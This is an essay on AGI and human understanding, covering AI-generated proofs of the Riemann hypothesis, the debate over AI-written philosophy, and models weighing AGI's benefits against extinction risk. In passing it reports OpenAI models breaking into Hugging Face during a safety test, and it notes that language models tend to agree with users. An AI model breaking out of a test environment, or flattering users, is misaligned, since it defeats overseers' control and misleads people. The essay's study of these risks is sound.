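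Quiggin thought he could refute the majority view with the example of a world that contains only one raven and one shoe, whose colours are unrelated. Looking at the shoe then tells you nothing about the raven. He tried the argument on OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, and learned that I. J. Good, who also predicted the intelligence explosion, had published a more complicated version in the 1960s. The tool's replies defended the majority view strongly enough to make him refine his position, which they eventually supported.

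A short calculation shows what each side gets right. Let the raven and the shoe each be black or white with equal probability. If you look at the shoe and it is white, the chance that the raven is black stays at 1/2, as Quiggin says. But suppose somebody picks an object at random from the *white* things and brings it to you. Before you look, it is equally likely that only the raven is white, only the shoe is white, or both are, so the chance that the raven is black is 1/3. If the object turns out to be the shoe, that chance rises to 2/3, because a white raven could have been picked instead.

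So the same white shoe can be evidence about ravens or not, depending on how you came across it. This fits Quiggin's final conclusion that nobody can work out what an observation supports without some model of the world. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and it replaces a vague puzzle with a clearer question. Philosophers who count a better understanding of the options as progress should count this, but most of it isn't new, and the AI's main contribution was to say so. Quiggin notes that language models usually come round to the user's view, so the tool's eventual agreement with him is very weak evidence that he is right. It might well have agreed with the opposite position if he had defended that for as long.

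### Whether authorship is evidence

Readers might ignore AI-written philosophy even when it is good. Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, argues that knowing a human expert wrote something is evidence that it deserves attention. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have limited time and often can't judge the details outside their own specialty, so they need clues about what to read and how far to trust it. Experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and he thinks they still reason better than language models. A philosopher who merely approves an AI's draft adds less than one who writes it, because it is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written papers, though he doesn't oppose every use of AI in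 writing.

The philosopher Dale Miller replied that acceptance by a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Whether he is right depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that 5% of the papers human philosophers submit are worth reading, compared with 0.5% of AI papers, and that reviewers accept 60% of the worthwhile papers and 5% of the rest. Then about 39% of the published human papers are worth reading, but only 6% of the published AI ones. If reviewers accepted 0.1% of the rest instead of 5%, the figures would be 97% and 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary peer review doesn't make authorship irrelevant. Peer review has probably also become less reliable, because AI-generated submissions are flooding some journals, according to Weinberg.

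A rule against AI papers would be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky worries that editors would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trusted. Some philosophers would rather have journals accept AI papers that a human sponsors and takes responsibility for. The editors of *Mind*, *Philosophical Review* and several other journals plan to discuss a common policy at New York University in April 2027.

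Schwitzgebel's argument is also about today's AI systems. If AI papers were worth reading more often than human ones, then by the same reasoning readers should start with the AI papers. Laas gives a reason that might still apply to later systems. Epicurus recommends pleasure as the purpose of life based on what he learned as a mortal creature with a body, so there is some hope that his advice will work for other such creatures, whereas ChatGPT's recommendation comes from patterns in its training data. This difference matters for advice on how to live, but much less for the puzzle about ravens, where the author's experience of pleasure is irrelevant.

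One reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's argument said they used to assume that difficult writing by a human philosopher made sense and was worth working through. They had no such confidence in a difficult passage from Claude. That is reasonable when a system sometimes writes nonsense, but it would also lead readers to skip a machine's best ideas, since a really new idea in philosophy is usually hard to follow at first. Mathematicians had less of a problem with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean had confirmed it before anyone tried to understand it.

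## Whether machine discoveries give people understanding

Thanks to Lean, mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before any of them could fully explain why. An AGI might often leave people in this position. It could supply a true answer, a justification people can check, or an explanation they can understand and use, but having one doesn't guarantee the others.

The sum of the first 100 odd numbers is 10,000. A list of all 99 additions would justify this answer, since anyone could check each line, but it wouldn't show why the total is a perfect square. A picture explains why. Three dots fit around two sides of a single dot to make a 2-by-2 square, five more make a 3-by-3 square, and each further odd number adds the next L-shaped border. Someone who has seen this can add up the first million odd numbers in their head, and may start to wonder about cubes.

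How much AGI would help depends on whether people want answers or explanations. A patient needs a drug that works and a trial that proves it, while a physicist who asks why the universe is expanding wants the reason. Bostrom's formula values a discovery by how many years early it arrives, but the answer and the explanation can arrive in different years. Suppose mathematicians would otherwise have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 and understood their proof straight away. Claude's proof then brought the answer forward by 24 years. If they need until 2036 to understand it, they gain 14 years of understanding. If they never understand it, and nobody looks for a clearer proof, they would have done better to wait.

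### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) is the classic statement that mathematics aims at understanding. Thurston, a topologist and Fields medalist, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought it was a mistake to begin by asking how they prove theorems. He observed that people who are new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list.

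Thurston's more serious example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. The proof caused a controversy. Thurston thought this was because mathematicians still wanted to understand the theorem even though they knew it was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

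Thurston thought that understanding something partly meant having several ways to think about it. A derivative can be thought of as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation to a function, or what one sees of a graph under an increasingly powerful microscope. The differences between these ideas start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions.

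Thurston had also seen in his own early work what happens when answers arrive faster than explanations. He worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought the subject still had more to offer, and blamed his own papers, which only readers with his background could follow, and a system that gave credit for theorems and so left other mathematicians little to gain. For his next subject, he sent about 1,200 people notes on how he thought about it, and many of them ran seminars on the notes.

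This is one man's diagnosis, but some mathematicians have described a similar effect from AI. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of a grand insight without a fully published proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from himself to others. An insight that satisfies its discoverer may leave everyone else unsure whether they can build on it.

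De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, accept both sides of that dispute. They distinguish a logical proof, whose steps a machine could check, from an intelligible proof, which people can grasp and use, and argue that a real solution has to be both. In the past, proofs usually met both conditions, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible.

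### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They conceded that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields, that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, and that their profession would have to adapt.

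The medallists objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that churning out verdicts of true or false could "destroy fertile ground". They complained that companies rushed to announce results, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

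Tao, who signed the declaration, had made the argument more fully the month before. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. Progress on one stage used to bring progress on the rest, so mathematicians could reward people for finding proofs and trust that understanding would follow. Tao expects AI to change this by producing proofs faster than anyone can absorb them. If mathematicians can digest 50 major proofs a year and AI raises the supply from 50 to 500, the backlog will grow by 450 a year. OpenAI's October release added 372 families of results in a day.

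Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Alpöge would have failed this test in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". Tao's rule would make somebody responsible for explaining each proof, but here it would also have kept the proof from the people most likely to explain it.

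Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Understanding an AI's proof may also take many people. However, the people who wrote the classification each understood their own part, so they could explain it to the others. A group that receives a proof from an AI system may have to start without anyone who understands any of it.

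### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge's original Lean proof was close to a pure justification. Only one of its files contained comments, and it took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's proof checker in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This is partly why the computer checks described earlier are convincing.

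Volunteers who tried to shorten the proof found that the final argument took up 6.6% of it. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, many of which nobody had formalized in Lean before. Deleting unused code removed at most about 8% of the proof, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, both written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and includes notes and a reader's guide. The other has about 76,000 lines, some 230 times fewer than the original, and compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. According to ITHome, Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across what had been separate files, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new reasoning.

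The shorter proof was easier to handle but not necessarily easier to understand, since its authors had written it to use as few lines as possible. When they released it, no mathematician had read it through. Most of what people have learned so far comes from attempts to retell the argument in ordinary mathematical language:

- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from three AI systems, explained the main argument in 15 steps. His longer draft runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).
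- Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the proof in much more detail. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did a large share of the writing and that nobody has independently reviewed either one in full.
- On December 2, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which sets out the core logic, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

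(Alpöge had announced that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that he was joking, but several outlets had reported the figure as fact.)

The overall structure of the argument is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into 14 components and traces nearly all the difficulty to one estimate. The estimate puts an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes. This limit holds at every point in certain stretches of numbers, which can be found as far out as one likes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum past the limit, so there can't be one. Because the function is symmetrical, a zero to the left would imply another to the right, so the left side is ruled out too. Mathematicians already understood these last steps well.

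The new ideas are in the estimate, which depends on a tension between divisibility and size. In a simple version, a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size, so proving that it is smaller than a million proves that it is zero. According to Root.cz, the proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Rubinstein's account also describes a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves. According to Understanding AI, Tao had said in March that people prized the problem partly because they expected a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The machine's proof seems to contain what mathematicians hoped to find, though they had to work to extract it.

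Others are already trying to extend the method. On November 29, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a version for a wider family of zeta functions. This version assumes three results from the literature, and people still have to check that the Lean statements match them. The speed of this extension suggests that the method is reusable, but it is weaker evidence that people understand the method, because AI systems can reuse it too.

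The mathematician James Maynard, another of the medallists, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, according to Thurston's essay, experts quickly came to believe it because they followed its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Computers checked every detail of the Riemann hypothesis proof before experts understood its ideas, which they are still working out.

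### How AI has changed what scientists study

In the experimental sciences, people may think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave an early warning of three mistakes that scientists who trust AI might make. They might mistake accurate predictions for a deep understanding of what they are predicting. They might believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help test. And they might treat AI as having no point of view, although its training data and developers give it one. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would produce more but understand less. They based their argument on psychology and philosophy and did not measure whether any of this was happening.

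In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao and three colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. They then compared those papers with the rest, and scientists who used AI with those who didn't.

| Measure | Difference associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published by each scientist | 3.02 times as many |
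| Citations received | 4.84 times as many |
| Becoming a project leader | 1.37 years earlier |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63% smaller |
| Scientists' engagement with one another's work | 22% lower |

The researchers measured the range of topics by placing each paper at a point in an abstract space, with similar papers close together, and calculating how widely the points spread. They suggest that AI draws scientists toward questions that already have plenty of data. This can help each scientist's career but harm science, because somebody has to study the questions that lack data before any data on them can exist.

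The career figures probably overstate how much AI helps scientists, since ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to adopt it. The 4.63% narrowing is modest, and scientists who concentrate on fewer topics might understand them better. Much of the AI in the study was specialised software for analysing data. An AGI that could design its own experiments wouldn't be limited to topics with existing data, so the findings may apply less to AGI than to the specialised tools that some people prefer to it.

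### Results or activities

Some people value inquiry for the experience of doing it, and they might lose something even if AGI explained everything perfectly. The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos challenged this attitude by arguing that a journal would be making a grave error if it rejected a paper containing a cure for a deadly disease because AI had written it. Pinillos asked why a philosophy journal should be any different.

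In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that scholars who could improve a paper with AI, and who see no serious drawback in doing so, ought to use it. He says nobody would respect a cancer researcher who did worse work because it was more fun. One philosopher had replied to Pinillos that using AI would be like looking up the answer to the day's Wordle, a word puzzle. Bloom answers that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures.

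Kaufman thinks the comparison with medicine misunderstands philosophy. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he argues that after millennia of disagreement philosophers will never assemble a "pile of truths". He considers philosophy closer to literature because it expresses a particular person's history, outlook and voice, and he thinks talking to other philosophers is essential to the work. On this view, it matters who had an idea and how they arrived at it.

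Several readers disagreed. One made a similar point to Chalmers, that questions leave philosophy once they are answered, and gave the example of whether matter is made of atoms. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophy accumulates a different kind of result, knowledge of which arguments fail and why, and that AI should be very good at producing it. But a third argued that even if philosophy does aim at truths, philosophers may gain more from working them out themselves than from getting them sooner.

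Bloom's comparison works for medicine because a patient can benefit from a drug that somebody else discovered and understands. But nobody can benefit from an understanding of free will that exists only in someone else's head. That means people have to do their own thinking, not that a human has to have the idea first. Students get a great deal from working through Plato's arguments, and they could work through an AGI's in the same way. They would lose the chance to have the ideas first, which matters much more to professional philosophers than to everybody else.

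The loss might be larger if people need to make discoveries to become good at understanding them. One of Bloom's readers distinguished lifting weights from using a forklift, which is better for moving boxes but useless for getting stronger. In mathematics, people have traditionally produced results and developed their abilities at the same time, since students learn to do research by solving problems that nobody has solved. If AI solves all the suitable problems, universities will have to find another way to train the people who are supposed to understand its proofs.

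*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students, defines mathematics as a human practice that would be dead if no humans did it. That definition doesn't settle how much anyone should pay for the practice. Crooked Timber suggests that professional mathematics may become a kind of personal virtuosity, more like modern art, which universities already know how to support.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematics has always included posing questions, inventing concepts and building theories as well as solving problems. They therefore don't want mathematicians to retreat to doing it for its own sake, as chess players did with chess after computers beat them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI has already finished mathematics, but it would be less helpful if AGI were built, since AGI would by definition match people at those other tasks too.

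### Asking AI to explain itself

People who can't understand an AI's discovery can ask the AI to explain it. In September, Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, found that AI was still much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. His paper *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) describes solutions that are often cryptic, messy and full of unnecessary calculation, even when they contain important new ideas. But two months later Claude wrote the readable version of the Riemann proof along with its guide, and helped Rubinstein with his account. There is no obvious reason why AI should stay bad at explaining things, and an AGI would, by definition, explain them at least as well as a human teacher.

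Even with better explanations, however, people would still have to work to understand. Cohn argues that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher. They have to question the ideas and rebuild them, which takes time that AI can shorten but not eliminate. Tao adds that an explanation can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, covering them in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. An AI that smoothed over every difficulty might leave readers feeling that they had understood an argument they couldn't use. Giving them a related problem to solve without the AI would be a simple test.

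### Cures that nobody understands

The other reply is that people often don't need an explanation to benefit from a discovery. Aspirin relieved patients' headaches for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. If an AGI designed a cancer drug that no biologist could explain, a trial could still show that patients who took it lived longer.

According to Laas, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects that if nobody understands how such a drug works, there will be nobody to turn to when something goes wrong. A company can be legally responsible for a drug it doesn't understand, but it would find it harder to learn why the drug had harmed someone or which patients should avoid it. Cohn objects that people who lack understanding often ask for the wrong thing. Someone who wants to avoid a stroke might ask for a drug that lowers blood pressure, and a drug could do that without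 preventing strokes. These are good reasons to want an explanation as well as the drug, but few patients with a fatal disease would refuse the drug until somebody found one.

Philosophy has no equivalent of the clinical trial. If an AGI produced an argument that some ordinary practice was terribly wrong, people could test the claim only by following the argument. If they couldn't understand it, they would also lack a justification for believing the claim. They might still defer to the AGI because it had been right about other things, as patients defer to doctors. But a society that gave up a practice for that reason would be obeying an authority and couldn't tell a moral discovery from a mistake.

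## Whether the benefits justify the risk

Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction the benefits of AGI would justify. Their answers range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mostly on which benefits they count and whose.

On the person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The loss from extinction would then be the rest of the lives of about 8 billion people. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the loss would also include all the lives that would have followed. People who hold different views on this can reach opposite conclusions about whether to build AGI even when they agree on every fact.

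### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of superintelligence often compare building it to playing Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months. The operation might kill them immediately, but if it works they will gain many healthy years. Declining it isn't safe either, though it might make sense to wait for a better surgeon.

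Bostrom thinks the comparison fits because about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's annual chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy whenever

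(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate without AGI and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases expected quality-adjusted life if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If AGI only raised life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

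### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after safety research has made AI less dangerous. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom's second model looks for the best moment. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate *r*, which is 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year, his equations imply launching once the risk is down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

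He sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant death rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by slightly less than two percentage points, too little to make up for the 2.5% of people who would die in the meantime.

Here are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

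| Annual fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best launch date is latest when the risk starts high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow, so in the slow case it is usually best to launch immediately and accept the risk.

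In the model, less risk is acceptable if people care less about benefits that are far in the future, as many do. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between building AGI now and never building it then falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting can have the opposite effect if AGI would make life much better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

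People also tend to dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When Bostrom adds a degree of caution taken from health economics studies, the waits get somewhat longer. For example, with discounting and a doubled quality of life, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 8.4 years instead of 6.7.

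### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model in which safety research speeds up once an AGI exists, because researchers can then study it directly instead of only weaker systems. He supposes they could reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and finally 2% a year.

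Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and research lowers that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for about nine months once AGI is ready. If developers could also speed up the work before AGI, the best plan, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to skip the five years entirely and pause for about 16 months, because research is much more productive once AGI exists.

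Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then slow down before launch relies on rates of research progress that nobody has measured. It also assumes the AGI is harmless while researchers study it, because in the model the catastrophe can happen only at launch. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety test, the stage at which Bostrom wants developers to slow down. If the danger comes when developers first switch the system on, hurrying to that point gives up the slower research they could have done beforehand, without gaining the faster research they expected to do afterward.

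The case for haste would also weaken if people could live much longer without AGI. If AGI is already available and carries a 50% risk, the best pause in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years at a discount rate of 3%. If medicine developed without AGI had already reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, an important gap because people who want discoveries from narrower AI are hoping for it.

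### How many people die during a delay

These models overstate the deaths caused by short delays because they assume a constant death rate. An annual rate of 2.5% among 8.2 billion people would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. Real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age, so the great majority of people alive today would survive a delay of several years.

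Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate. If AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay under that assumption is eight months. The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year and will rise somewhat as today's population ages. With that rate, the best delay is around ten years. The constant rate distorts the model's results less for delays of many decades, since most people alive today would be dead by then anyway.

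### What knowledge alone would justify

The benefits Bostrom considers are mostly medical, so we can infer little from his results about whether answers in physics or philosophy would justify the risk. A simple example, with numbers that are not his, separates the value of those answers from the medical benefits.

Suppose AGI's discoveries made everyone's life 10% better without making it any longer. By Bostrom's rule, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Now suppose the risk is 5% today and would be 1% after ten years of safety research, and keep his constant death rate, under which about 78% of people survive the ten years. Counting a person's expected remaining life without AGI as 1, launching now is worth

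0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045,

and waiting ten years is worth

0.221 + 0.779 × 0.99 × 1.1 ≈ 1.069.

The 0.221 is the life that people can expect to enjoy during the ten years. Waiting is the best choice here, and both options beat never launching. If AGI also gave people 1,400-year lives, every year after a successful launch would be part of a life 35 times as long, and the order would change:

| Choice | Life 10% better | Life 10% better and 1,400 years long |
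|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 1 | 1 |
| Launch now | 1.045 | 36.6 |
| Wait ten years | 1.069 | 29.9 |

So in this example the reason to hurry comes from the longer lives rather than the knowledge, and much of it depends on the exaggerated death rate. At a realistic rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, waiting would score roughly 35.5, only slightly less than launching now.

Knowledge alone could justify launching now if it made life about 24% better. A theory of quantum gravity seems unlikely to do that. Ethical knowledge might be more likely to, if there are hidden moral catastrophes of the kind Williams describes, but many of their victims may be animals or future people, whom this calculation leaves out.

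### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave nearly the opposite advice because he counted future people. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if humanity could eventually settle other parts of the universe, a delay of a century would waste a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom's own figure was more than ten million. In the illustration above, waiting ten years lowers the risk by four points, so on this view the benefit far outweighs the delay.

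On the impersonal view, waiting forever isn't best, because something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk from superintelligence against these other dangers. In that model, if the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 16 years, until the risk from AI is slightly below 1%. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, with the same risk from AI, it is best to launch immediately.

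The two calculations are almost the same, differing mainly in the annual risk of waiting, which is 2.5% for the average person in Bostrom's model but only 0.1% for humanity. A person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct, so anyone who cares about humanity's survival can be much more patient.

People alive today could lose a great deal from that patience. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that a leading argument for giving the far future great weight implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices to lower existential risk. They argue that a democratic government couldn't base its policy on that and doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

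### What wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. He estimates that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

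How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly additional wealth loses its value. Jones writes the well-being from consuming an amount *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *ū* is a constant that makes living better than dying and *γ* is the curvature. When *γ* is 1, he uses the logarithm of *c* instead, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whichever value of *γ* is right, because the risk would cost 12% of consumption.

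The drop is sharp because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, if current well-being is 6, infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, an improvement of about 17%, which would not justify much risk. By comparison, the 10% improvement assumed above for knowledge alone looks generous, though the value of understanding the universe may not level off as the value of consumption does.

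Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble and allows AI to halve death rates, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that people should accept:

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
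| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones explains that longer life and extinction can both be measured in years of life, so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply. He and Bostrom therefore agree that longer life could justify a large gamble, even though Jones started from economic growth.

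Jones also finds that caring about the future doesn't always favour caution. If society barely discounts the future and AI doubles everyone's lifespan from then on, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would get the longer lives. Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever, so this result need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If people could use the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, they would lose only ten years of the benefit by waiting.

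Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses for safety research, as well as economic growth from sources other than AI. Including this other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who will get richer anyway have less to gain from taking it. A later correction to the code revealed cases the original had missed in which a pause was worthwhile.

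Another option is to pay for safety research, which doesn't require agreement on when AGI should be built. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, more than the country's annual output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

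### The dispute over footnote 21

One of the sharpest criticisms of Bostrom's paper concerns footnote 21, which allows the probability of doom to stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

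Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also suggested that killing a random group of people might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. He noted that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about even when everyone had the same chance.

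The first reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem, because high risks are also acceptable under the later models. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The life expectancy of people alive today is then 774 years. If they waited 76 years for the risk to reach 1%, it would be about 240, because most of them would die first. Someone who accepts the model therefore has to prefer the earlier launch. The reply about equality is also an odd defence of the gamble, since outcomes are equal in a catastrophe only because nobody survives.

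Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction because each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this difference could lower the acceptable risk.

### Who gains and who consents

The best date for AGI differs from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Sick and poor people also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should aim for an earlier launch.

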